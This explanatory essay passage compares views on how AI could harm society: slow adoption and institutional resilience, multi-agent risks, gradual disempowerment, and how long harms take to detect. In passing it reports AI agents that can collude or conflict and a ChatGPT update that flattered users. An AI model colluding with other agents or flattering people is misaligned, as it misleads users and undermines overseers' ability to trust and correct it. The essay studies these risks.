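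A second position puts more weight on the world around the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They see making models safe as one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb failures and recover.

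Narayanan and Kapoor made the case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests and far worse in hospitals. A careful trial in one or two hospitals would have exposed this failure, so it did not depend on how widely the tool was used, but it does show why cautious organisations adopt AI slowly.

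A third group expects new risks as AI takes over more activity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes how agents that are safe individually can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces that work, people could lose their influence without any system seizing power.

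These positions overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. None of the supporters claims that testing one model is enough, and none objects to learning from experience. They disagree first about whether people will learn in time. Suppose a harm takes L months to notice and AI's share of a market doubles every D months. By the time anyone notices the harm, the share will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a six-month delay, a 5% share grows to about 7% if it doubles every year, and to 40% if it doubles every two months.

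How soon a harm is discovered depends on who can see it. ChatGPT's users complained about flattery within two days because they could see it on their screens. German drivers could not see that margins had risen because both local stations had bought pricing software, and economists working from price records took about three years to report it. Iterative deployment is well suited to catching problems that users can see, but poorly suited to catching market-wide ones unless somebody independent collects data on whole markets.

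Slow adoption would give more time, but the share that matters is software's share of a single market. Software can take over the petrol stations of a small town, or the first round of hiring in one profession, while its share of the whole economy is still tiny. Kapoor and colleagues may therefore be right about the average pace of adoption but wrong about the pace in the markets where trouble starts.

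The deepest disagreement is over whether institutions outside the AI systems will be able to notice a failure and step in, which resilience requires. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this can be taken for granted, because the institutions may come to run on the same systems. OpenAI could withdraw its update in a day because it had kept an earlier version, but a company that has dismissed its recruiters cannot replace them that quickly. A regulator that relies on the same few models as the banks may make the same mistakes.

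The market experiments partly support both sides. Simple limits outside the models prevented the simulated crashes, which favours resilience. But the ordinary exchange pause, designed for older kinds of trading, never started. Existing institutions may therefore need new safeguards before AI's share grows, and those safeguards have to keep working when the models are wrong.
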